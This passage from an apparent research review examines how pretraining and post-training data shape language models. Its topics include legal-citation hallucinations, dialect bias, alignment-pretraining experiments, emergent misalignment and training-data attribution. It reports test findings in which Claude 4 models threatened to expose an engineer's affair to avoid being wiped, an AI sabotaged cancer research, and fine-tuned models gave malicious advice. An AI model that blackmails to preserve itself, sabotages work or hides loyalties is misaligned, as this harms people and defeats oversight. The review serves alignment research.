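Instructions can also make a model decline to answer more often. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, gave 21 models legal questions based on 1,000 recent American opinions and asked which cases the court had cited. Without access to a database, no model scored above 7 out of 100. The team then told three small models not to guess. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, went from always naming a case to declining 37% of the time, but its correct answers stayed near zero.

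The low scores may understate the models' ability, because a real and relevant case counts as a failure if the court didn't cite it. More legal text in training didn't help much with this task. SaulLM-54B, a model adapted to law, was the best of the 21 at spotting errors in citations, but it scored under 5 when it had to recall them. It differs from the other models in more than its training text, so this is only a hint that recall requires many repetitions of each case in training, not just a lot of legal text.

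How well the training data covers a topic may affect whether a model guesses, as well as what it knows. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models about obscure artworks and research papers, some real and some invented. The models often declined to answer when the item was invented, but guessed more when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that a few traces in the training data encourage guessing. They didn't test this on law, but it would explain the confident errors about the Saudi statute. In Alrajeh's study, 91% of the wrong citations came with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

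#### Real laws, wrongly cited

Invented cases are the best-known failure, and courts see them often. heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026) reports that researcher Damien Charlotin's database listed more than 1,300 court cases worldwide by April 2026 in which someone filed material with AI errors. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported 712 decisions in the same database. The rise doesn't show whether models are inventing more cases, because more lawyers are using them and more judges are checking.

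Models usually cite real statutes. Only 0.5% of the answers in Curran and colleagues' study named a law that did not exist. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) checked 5,140 citations by 15 models working without search. About 53% were correct, 45% pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and under 2% were fictitious.

Models seem to cite false precedents more often than false statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 67% of the precedents models cited in bar exam essays were false, against 15% of the statutes. One reason could be that each precedent appears in fewer documents. Another is that article numbers are easier to guess than case names. If a statute has 43 numbered articles, a guessed number has a good chance of matching a real one. The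 share of false citations therefore depends on how the law is cited as well as on the model.

The best models now do far better than the average. GPT-5.4 got 90% of its Colombian citations right, while the weakest model got 23%. GPT-5.4 also graded the answers, but human reviewers who checked a sample found that it graded its own more harshly than other models'. If all 15 models trained on similar amounts of Colombian law, which seems likely but is unknown, much of the gap in accuracy must come from how well each model learned from its text.

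The 15 models also made similar mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, the models that got an answer wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Shared training text could cause this, and so could a well-written wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 models was 84% accurate, compared with 91% for the best model alone.

#### When the model can look things up

Search should make gaps in the corpus matter less. On Fan and colleagues' legal questions, web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's error rate from 45% to 33% but left GPT-5.2's (in its reasoning mode) at about a third. On research questions, it cut Opus's rate from 84% to 30%. Specialised legal tools that search a database before answering also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites rates of 17–33% from a 2025 study.

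Some of these errors must have causes other than missing text. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) concludes that better retrieval alone is unlikely to fix the problem, because models also misstate the documents they are given and accept false assumptions in the question. Memory also seems to matter less when the prompt supplies the candidate answers. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), which asks models to match a citation with the right legal holding, found that models had learned much of the case law but did not depend on it. The coverage claim therefore applies mostly when models answer from memory.

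### Old cases and overruled ones

Dahl and colleagues found that models made errors most often on the Supreme Court's oldest and newest cases, and least often on those from 1953 to 1969, when the court under Earl Warren decided many of the landmark civil rights cases. This suggests that the quantity of older text doesn't by itself determine which cases a model knows best. The oldest cases may have too little modern commentary, and the newest too little commentary of any kind.

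Models still do poorly on new law. In the Colombian test, the hardest question in the written part asked which judge wrote a 2025 ruling, and four of the ten hardest asked for article numbers from a 2022 statute. Some of this law was too recent to be in the models' training data.

Dahl and colleagues also asked models when the Supreme Court had overruled each of 279 cases. GPT-4 gave the wrong year 73–81% of the time, though this is a strict test, since a model could know that a case was overruled without remembering the date. More worryingly, when asked the same question about cases the court had never overruled, GPT-4 supplied a year 53% of the time and Google's PaLM 2 always did. These models are old now, but a lawyer who asked them whether a case was still good law could easily have received a confident yes or a confident no.

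*Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* gave models the full text of opinions that overruled an earlier case and asked them to name that case, so they didn't need to rely on memory. GPT-5 named it for 82% of opinions since 1954 but only 35% of those before 1882. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell much less, from 75% to 65%. Both models read the same opinions, so archaic language can't be the whole reason for GPT-5's drop. Gemini may have trained on more nineteenth-century text, or it may just be better at finding a sentence in a long document. The oldest group had only 17 opinions, of which GPT-5 got 6 right and Gemini 11.

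This is decent evidence that some models read old law badly, but not that they prefer old law because there is more of it. To test that, researchers could ask ordinary questions whose answers changed when a case was overruled, without naming the case, and see whether the outdated answers came from areas where old text most outnumbers new. The deference rule in *Chevron* would be a good candidate, with forty years of text from before it was overruled and about two from after. The closest test in these studies is Alrajeh's question about a repealed Saudi article. Two of the four answers described the article as if it were in force, but four answers are too few to support a conclusion.

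### Attitudes in court opinions

A model trained on old court opinions may learn attitudes as well as rules from them. *Racial Bias in Legal Language* (Rice, Rhodes and Nteta, 2019) analysed more than six million American opinions using word embeddings, which place words close together if writers use them in similar contexts. Names common among African Americans were closer to unpleasant words, and names common among white Americans were closer to pleasant ones. *Gender Attitudes in the Judiciary* (Ash, Chen and Ornaghi, 2024) applied the technique to individual appeals judges. Judges whose opinions linked men with careers and women with families were more likely to reverse a lower court's decision if a woman had made it.

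In the second study, such associations correlated with how judges behaved, so they are hard to dismiss as an accident of vocabulary. The racial result is more ambiguous. Opinions are often about crimes, so the names of a group that police arrest more often will appear near unpleasant words even if every judge writes neutrally. A language model could pick up the association in both cases, but neither study tested whether one does.

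Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, gave models a statement attributed to a defendant, in either African American English or standard American English, and asked for a verdict. The prompts never mentioned race, and the statements had no bearing on the crime. The models convicted 69% of the defendants who used African American English and 62% of those who used standard American English. In hypothetical murder cases, they sentenced 28% of the first group to death and 23% of the second.

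Court opinions are probably not the main source of this bias. Judges write in standard English, and dialect appears mostly in the testimony they quote, so a model has probably learned far more from the web about how people regard dialect speakers. The experiment did not vary the training corpus, and it covered models up to GPT-4. Later work suggests the problem extends beyond one dialect. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) found negative associations with dialect speakers in every model tested, and these also affected the models' decisions about people. However, that study did not repeat the criminal cases. It also found that naming the dialect increased the bias more than using it did, whereas in the American work bias appeared mainly when race was not mentioned.

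### Models trained only on the past

The effect of old text in a modern corpus is hard to isolate because the corpus also holds later text that quotes, corrects and condemns it. A few teams have trained models only on old text. *A Language Model from 1913* describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on no text from after 1913. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes much smaller Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model whose training text stops at 1840.

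The cut-off is only meaningful if the corpus contains no later text. Lüshi-1840's developers used a language model to date their books, so a few later books could have been misdated and included. The team behind TypewriterLM, the 1913 model, tested for this by measuring how improbable descriptions of events from different years were under the model. Events after the cut-off were more improbable under TypewriterLM, while Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model, showed little change over time. The composition of the corpus therefore limits the knowledge these models contain.

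Training data also seems to shape the attitudes that models express. The Polish team prompted two models with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a stock phrase of the period, and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one imitated a population study and made up its figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, 82,000 in the whole province. When the prompt was a neutral opening for a news report, the larger model wrote a birth notice with no ethnic subject.

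The developers caution that this is limited evidence, essentially one sample with a loaded prompt and one without. But it does show that period text alone is enough to produce period prejudice, without post-training. It also fits the idea from the wargames that a prompt works as a clue to the kind of document a model is continuing.

A modern model should respond differently to the same phrase, because its corpus contains a century of historians' writing about antisemitism and old books are a small part of recent training mixtures. Results from these historical models therefore probably overstate the effect of old text in a mixed corpus. The risk would be greatest where later writers never responded to the old text, as is the case in much of the law. For example, few modern writers have criticised forgotten rulings on married women's property rights.

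Researchers could also use such models to test the age claim directly. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896) the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation, and an American model with a 1913 cut-off should treat that as settled law. Researchers could add increasing amounts of text from after 1954, when the court rejected segregated schools in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and measure how much is needed to change the model's answer. If a few documents were enough, the worry about forty years of text relying on *Chevron* would mostly go away.

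### Models and judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a model decides cases, rather than what it knows about them. They used GPT-4o to repeat an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges each ruled on a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, whereas GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to sympathy, as had law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran call the model a formalist, meaning that it applies the rule regardless of sympathy for the parties, and they could not prompt it to behave like the judges.

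Published opinions may explain this. A judge who is moved by a defendant's story will usually still write an opinion that rests on precedent, so a model trained on opinions would learn the reasons judges state but miss some of the others that influenced them. Panda and Reddie describe a similar gap in nuclear strategy between what governments say in public and what officials admit in private. The explanation also fits the students, who likewise learn law largely by reading opinions.

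The corpus explanation has two problems. First, students also learn that examiners reward the correct rule, and post-training may teach a model something similar by rewarding answers that look correct. Second, judges often tell the facts in a way that favours the side they are about to rule for, so a model could have learned from their opinions that sympathetic defendants tend to win. If the model had favoured such defendants, the corpus explanation could have accounted for that too.

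The evidence on both sides is also thin. Only 31 judges took part, about eight for each of the four versions of the case, and the model was tested on only one dispute. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) found that changing the format of a question can completely change how a model interprets a legal text, although Posner and Saran's prompts failed to change their model's result, which suggests that this result is fairly stable.

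Running the same appeal on a base model and on the assistant built from it would help identify why the assistant ignores sympathy. If the base model already ignored it, the habit would have come from pretraining, though the source could be published opinions or other text. If only the assistant ignored it, published opinions would be a much less likely cause.

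## Whether later training overrides what pretraining taught

Researchers disagree about how much of a base model's disposition survives post-training.

One view is that pretraining gives a model knowledge and skill but no settled values or disposition, since a base model can continue a pacifist's essay or a general's memoir equally well. Post-training then supplies them. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, think that the field's focus on post-training assumes something like this. But they cite a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that language models resist further training and revert to tendencies learned in pretraining. On this opposing view, post-training covers old tendencies without removing them, which is plausible given the sheer amount of pretraining.

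*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) starts from a position in between. On this view, a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, and post-training builds the assistant out of them. Post-training would then determine the assistant's character, but only within the range the corpus supplied.

The kind of experiment still missing for war, which gives identical post-training to models with different corpora, would test these views.

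### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice and colleagues ran such an experiment with text about AI. The web is full of stories and articles about AIs that deceive people or seize power, and the team suspected that a model told it is an AI assistant might behave accordingly. They trained four base models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The models differed in what they read about AI:

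- The unfiltered model read ordinary web text.
- The filtered model read web text without pages about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, and the team filled the gap by repeating other pages.
- The bad-example model read ordinary web text plus about 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents in which AIs misbehave.
- The good-example model read ordinary web text plus a similar amount in which AIs face the same temptations and behave well.

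The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues call the second option misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend. They used four wordings and put the options in both orders, because small models often favour the first option.

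The team modelled the synthetic documents closely on the test questions. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles and other online material, it generated about 2,800 documents of each kind, showing an AI in a similar situation. It generated none for the other 1,503 questions, which came from a textbook. These held-out questions test whether the models learned anything more general than how to act in the scenarios they had read about.

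All four models then went through the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the share of misaligned choices. The last two columns are for finished models with a system prompt (a standing instruction) that called them helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Base, article questions | Base, held-out questions | Finished, article questions | Finished, held-out questions |
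|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The good examples had a large effect on the base model, and almost all of it carried over to the held-out questions. The bad examples raised misaligned choices by 6 percentage points on the article questions and not at all on the held-out ones. Because the held-out questions are also about AI safety and use the same format, the results show that the effect of the good examples carried over within that subject, but not that it would carry over to others.

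Much of the difference survived post-training. On the article questions, the gap between the unfiltered and good-example models went from 35.5 points to 24.2:

share of the gap that survived = (33.5 − 9.3) / (44.7 − 9.2) ≈ 0.68

This result is good evidence against the view that pretraining leaves values open. It is weaker evidence that post-training could not have closed the gap, because the safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, while the test was about deception and power-seeking. The good-example model was also trained on more tokens about well-behaved AIs than there were in all the example conversations.

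In the same study, OLMo 2, an earlier open model of about the same size, made misaligned choices on 8% of the article questions with the same system prompt. Its training data cannot have included the synthetic documents, which did not exist yet. OLMo 2 differs from the four models in many ways, but evidently a model can reach a low rate without special pretraining text.

For ordinary corpora, comparing the unfiltered and filtered models is more relevant because it shows the effect of what people had actually written about AI. The gap between them was 14 points before post-training and 6 points after it. With other system prompts, it ranged from about 4 to 10 points. So the natural text still had some effect on the finished model, but much less than documents written to match the test.

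#### The bad-example model

The strangest result is that the bad-example model finished at 21%, well below the unfiltered model's 34%. If models simply kept the dispositions they picked up from pretraining text, the bad-example model should have finished highest.

The timing of bad examples seems to matter. Tice and colleagues also trained versions with far fewer bad examples, added only late in training. The figures below are again for the article questions, after post-training and with the same system prompt.

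| When the model read the bad examples | Tokens of bad examples | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 51% | 21% |
| During midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 42% |
| After midtraining | 0.5 billion | 74% | 43% |

A small amount of bad text near the end made the finished model worse than the unfiltered one, but eleven times as much, spread throughout, made it better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. A model trained on millions of accounts of AI deception might have a clearer concept of deception for later training to suppress.

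That can't be the whole explanation, because the bad-example model's misaligned choices fell sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of bad documents in its training data stayed the same. The team found no obvious error in the set-up. They trained each version only once, at a cost of roughly $35,000 per model, so part of the pattern could be chance.

The good examples did not clearly need to come early either. Without a system prompt, the finished model made misaligned choices 13% of the time if it was trained on the good examples throughout, 24% if only during midtraining, and 15% if only after midtraining.

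### Claude and the pretraining prior

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of a failure in Anthropic's finished models. In one test, a model reads a company's emails and learns that the employee about to wipe the model is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose the affair.

The team considered three explanations. Their training for good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, other parts of post-training might have encouraged it as a side effect, or post-training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They now think the third is mostly responsible. Nearly all the relevant post-training was ordinary chats, whereas the test let the model act on its own, for instance by sending emails. On this explanation, the model treated the prompt as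 the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs usually do in such stories.

Changing the AI's name gave some support to this idea. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. The weights and the situation were the same, so at least some of the model's restraint depended on the character that post-training had built. However, the model still misbehaved quite often when the AI was named Claude. The difference also shows only where the restraint came from, and the tendency to misbehave could have come from something other than fiction.

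To change the prior, the team then trained a base model further on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that behave well. They next trained it on a small set of ordinary conversations so that it could chat. The best version cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the benefits of constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

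These results show that document-style text can change how a model acts in situations the text doesn't describe, but not that science fiction caused the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues added good stories after pretraining and never trained a model without the bad ones. The good stories could have improved the model's behaviour whatever caused the blackmail. Tice and colleagues' filtered model comes closer to testing the effect of removing the bad stories, but their filter also removed news and research about AI, so the effect of fiction can't be isolated.

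The same study contains strong evidence that later training can override what pretraining taught if it conveys ethical reasoning, even indirectly. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in three tests reduced the average misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Conversations in which the AI advised a user on an ethical dilemma worked equally well with far fewer tokens.

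The two studies got different results with fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried stories about virtuous AIs, including public-domain novels rewritten with a kind AI companion, but these had much less effect than documents matched to the test. Their models may have been too small to apply a gentle story to a high-stakes choice. Anthropic's stories also described the characters' reasoning at length, which may have helped.

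### Longer and harder post-training

Commercial models now go through much more reinforcement learning than the models Tice and colleagues trained. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same synthetic documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. One version was trained on 340 million tokens of good examples, one on a similar amount of bad examples, and one on neither. All three then received training in reasoning about mathematics, code and science, but no safety training.

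On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions came out in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the first study. On more realistic conversations, the good and bad examples mostly had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as the one trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, their averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that training on either kind of example may make AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, which would fit the unexpected success of the bad-example version.

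This is a serious problem for any claim that pretraining fixes a model's character, but not a complete refutation, because OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining and used less than a tenth as many tokens.

Minder and colleagues found that introducing moral commentary early in training can matter. They added short first-person moral comments to about 10% of the documents in a corpus and trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on it. Models trained on the comments from the start made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, by about 18 percentage points at the larger size. Models trained on them only in the final stage showed no such improvement. However, adding the comments in the final stage was enough to improve resistance to harmful requests.

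The improvement in the dilemmas appeared when post-training used conversations in the same reflective style as the comments, but mostly disappeared with ordinary conversations. This could help explain why the studies disagree. Anthropic's documents and later training described the same character, whereas OpenAI's documents were about various fictional AIs and its later training was about solving problems. A disposition from pretraining may need post-training to connect it with the assistant, except on questions very close to the documents, where it seems to show up anyway.

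In one check, Minder and colleagues isolated what pretraining contributed. The comments in their pretraining data cited numbered articles of a constitution. The team removed every example citing a given article from post-training, then asked questions that called for it. The model whose pretraining data included the article still cited it, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while a model with ordinary pretraining never did. The first model must therefore have learned the citation in pretraining.

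Training on unrelated material can also weaken a disposition. Minder and colleagues trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. This weakened the values of every model, although those trained on the comments from the start stayed ahead of the others. Adding back 3,000 safety examples restored most of the loss. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in one run of a larger model, where behaviour taught partly in midtraining lasted longer than behaviour taught only in post-training, but both weakened.

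*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also gives a theoretical reason to expect some traits to survive post-training. Post-training corrects only observable behaviour, and a sincerely well-behaved assistant would give the same answers during training as one that merely pretends, so post-training could not favour one over the other. If pretraining made the pretender seem the more natural character, post-training would not correct that.

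Geodesic Research, the group behind *Alignment Pretraining*, now thinks that reinforcement learning on long tasks may be the most important source of misalignment, and it aims to find priors that persist through that training. The effects of pretraining text last through light post-training, but nobody has shown that they reliably last through heavier post-training.

### Bad professional advice

A small amount of later training can also undo good behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4o (training it further on a small dataset) to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

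Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect with professional advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and personal finance, and wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to them. GPT-4o became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. A model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. In health, the effect appeared when a quarter of the answers (1,500) were subtly wrong.

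Later work has found that even fewer examples can be enough to make a model misaligned. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to 44 test questions were then misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced a slightly higher rate. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers to questions outside medicine 26.8% of the time.

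Such figures can overstate how far the damage spreads. Ten of Wang and colleagues' 44 test questions were about health, so a model trained on bad health advice could score badly just by repeating that kind of advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) therefore count only behaviour outside the subject of the fine-tuning, and separate misbehaviour from a general loss of ability. They still found that misbehaviour spread beyond that subject across eight open models and 13 datasets, while matching datasets with good answers produced almost none. However, two models with the same overall score could misbehave in quite different ways.

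How often fine-tuning causes misalignment depends on the data and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion weights. It usually appeared after a model had learned most of the task, so stopping early often prevented it. With medical data, stopping early prevented the spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. Paulo and colleagues, by contrast, found misalignment in every model they trained on bad advice, including some with only about a billion weights. Misalignment may spread more easily from bad advice than from bad code because so many of the test questions are requests for advice.

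#### Pretraining's part in the effect

Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence than it first appears for the view that post-training decides everything. A few hundred examples can undo a model's earlier safety training, but they contain only bad advice on a subject such as careers, so they can't have taught the model to recommend bank robbery. Wang and colleagues think that behaviour came from pretraining.

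They used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, and found one that they call the toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In samples of web text, the feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Their explanation runs as follows:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate many characters, including villains, because this helps it predict text.
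2. Fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting bad advice.
3. Strengthening a villainous character makes all bad advice more probable, so training does that instead of teaching thousands of separate errors.
4. The character also has opinions about crime and power, which then show up in unrelated answers.

This fits the view that post-training selects among characters from the pretraining text. The toxic persona experiments show that the feature affects behaviour, but the team did not retrain GPT-4o on text without villains, so the link to pretraining text is an inference. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes the cause as still disputed.

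*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the link using small models and invented tasks instead of language. The researchers varied how much of the pretraining data showed the bad version of each task. For tasks that were hard to learn, bad behaviour seemed to spread only if the pretraining data had included the bad version.

Tice and colleagues found that their examples of well-behaved AIs, added to the corpus, gave no protection against emergent misalignment. Such examples might be expected to help if villains in the corpus are part of the cause.

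#### Reversing the damage

Good examples late in training can quickly suppress misbehaviour learned earlier. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, and about 120 examples of secure code were enough to suppress the misalignment. Correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, worked nearly as well.

The repair may be shallower than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that an equally rapid recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in answer length. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could switch models repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that repaired models became fully misaligned again after a few steps of bad training. The earlier training evidently has a lasting effect, much as Ji and colleagues claim pretraining does.

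Good behaviour can spread in the same way as bad. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) combined ordinary reinforcement learning with a small amount of training on traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 tests that it had not trained on. When the extra examples covered only health, it also became less deceptive in other fields. It later resisted fine-tuning on bad medical advice far better than a comparison model did, particularly outside medicine. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the resistance might come from reinforcement learning in general. Even so, this is the strongest evidence here that post-training can build a disposition that spreads and lasts without changing the pretraining data.

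### From an AI's self-image to war, medicine and law

The experiments on pretraining mostly concern how a model acts in the role of an AI, and a document about a trustworthy AI describes the character the model will later play. A history of a border war describes governments, so a model asked for advice must take the further step of inferring what a particular government should do from what governments usually do. General archives are also less concentrated, and none contains 2,800 documents about each decision a defence ministry might face, all reaching the same conclusion.

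There is some direct evidence on whether text about AI affects professional advice, and it is discouraging. On an OpenAI test of difficult situations in fields including health and law, the model trained on text about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on text about well-behaved AIs. Personality tests by Tice and colleagues were also discouraging. The documents about AI made little difference to general traits such as agreeableness, and post-training removed most of their effect on darker traits.

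A pretraining prior seems most likely to show in war. Post-training probably includes many conversations about symptoms and contracts but few about mobilising an army, so a model would have less guidance there. The nuclear strikes by GPT-4-Base fit this idea, though one erratic base model is weak evidence. Claude's response to a change of name is another reason to expect this. Wargames usually cast the model as a head of state, and the assistant character's restraint may weaken in that role. Researchers could easily test this by running the same crisis twice, once with the model as president and once as the president's AI adviser. More escalation by the president would suggest that post-training had restrained the assistant without changing the model's predictions of how leaders behave.

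The findings on bad advice apply more directly in medicine and law, because hospitals and law firms may fine-tune models on their own records. Those records will contain mistakes, but few deliberate ones. Paulo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that models did not become broadly misaligned when the insecure code was explained as teaching material, so apparent intent seems to matter. A model fine-tuned on old notes that use the race-adjusted kidney formula would probably learn the formula without becoming broadly misaligned, though none of these studies tested honest but outdated advice.

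The held-out constitution articles are a closer parallel for legal facts. A model still cited articles that post-training never mentioned, though less often. By the same logic, a developer could correct a model's account of *Chevron* by including the overruling in post-training, but could hardly do so for every minor overruled case. For those, the model would still depend on pretraining unless it could look the case up.

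## How to trace a behaviour to its training data

To correct a model's account of an overruled case, or its readiness to mobilise an army, developers need to know which training texts are responsible. Searching the corpus shows whether it contains a text, but not whether that text affected the model's answer. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate how the answer would change if the model had never seen the text. Retraining the model without the text measures the change directly. Each method gives better evidence than the one before but takes more computation, so it makes sense to start with a search and retrain only to test a specific suspicion.

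### Counting and searching

To count how often diseases were mentioned near demographic groups, researchers had to choose their terms first and then scan the whole corpus. An index lets anyone look up any phrase in seconds.

Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, uses an index called a suffix array. The index works like a list made by copying out the corpus from its first word to the end, then from its second word to the end, and so on, and sorting the copies alphabetically. It stores only the position where each copy starts. All the copies that begin with the same phrase, such as "massed troops at the border", form one block in the list, and the number of copies in the block is the number of times the phrase occurs. Infini-gram finds the edges of the block by repeatedly halving the part of the list it searches, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion tokens.

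Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this index to build a tool that matches a model's answer against all of its training data. It covers OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and searches 3.2 billion documents from pretraining, midtraining and post-training. It works in five steps:

1. It finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keeps only the longest version of each.
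2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each stretch and keeps the stretches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. An answer of 458 tokens, the average in the team's speed test, keeps 23 of them.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping stretches, and merges snippets from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard keyword-search score that favours documents sharing rare words with the question and answer.

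The first three steps are the slowest and take about 4.5 seconds. The tool is useful for checking facts. If OLMo writes that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a reader can open a training document with the same words and judge whether its source is reliable. But the matching documents are often only loosely related to the conversation. When GPT-4o rated the top document's relevance from 0 to 3, the average was 1.82.

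#### Moral judgements in OLMo 2

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, used OLMoTrace on 26,382 English answers to moral questions, such as whether it is acceptable to break a particular rule. Only about 3.1% of the tokens in the answers matched the retrieved training text word for word. The share was nearly the same for right and wrong answers (judged against human verdicts), and most matches were in the model's reasoning rather than its final verdict. The team concludes that the model draws general patterns from many texts instead of copying moral judgements. The low overlap is evidence against copying, but exact-phrase matching cannot identify which texts the general patterns came from.

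Pretraining supplied 96.4% of the retrieved documents, almost the same share as a random draw would give, because pretraining documents make up 97.4% of everything that OLMoTrace searches. The figure is therefore not evidence that the model learned its morals in pretraining. Post-training documents make up about 0.05% of what is searched but 2.8% of what was retrieved, so they turned up roughly 50 times as often as their number would predict. This doesn't show that post-training shaped the verdicts, because post-training data contains many step-by-step explanations, and an answer in the same format will match them wherever the model learned its morals.

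#### Why a match is not a cause

Suppose a model recommends "a credible threat of force" and the tool finds the phrase in an essay on deterrence. If a thousand other documents contain the same phrase, deleting the essay would probably change nothing. The essay might also quote the phrase to criticise it. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of an answer or as support for it.

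The text that did teach the advice may also use different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this on code by renaming the variables, which doesn't change what a program does. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets but fell far behind another method on those longer than 15 tokens, because each new name broke up the match. A paraphrased argument about nuclear strategy would cause the same problem, so the lack of a match is weak evidence that a text had no influence.

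Counts are more useful for deciding what to test next. Kim and colleagues found a link between word frequencies and accuracy across four corpora, but they call it only an association because the corpora also differed in genre and in how their developers had cleaned them. They got stronger evidence by retraining on different selections from a single corpus.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how much a training text *z* affected a behaviour *f*, without retraining the model:

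influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and *f* is any number that measures the behaviour, such as a score for how strongly the model favours mobilising. L(z, θ) is the loss on the text, which is high when the model finds the text improbable. The formula has three parts:

- ∇f(θ), the gradient of the output, lists how fast *f* rises as each weight increases.
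- ∇L(z, θ), the gradient of the training example, lists how fast the loss on the text rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way, to lower the loss, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- H, the curvature matrix or Hessian, records how sharply the loss on the whole corpus bends as the weights move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks any change that the rest of the corpus resists.

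Adding another copy of the text to a corpus of N texts should change *f* by about the influence divided by N, and removing a copy should change it by the same amount in the opposite direction.

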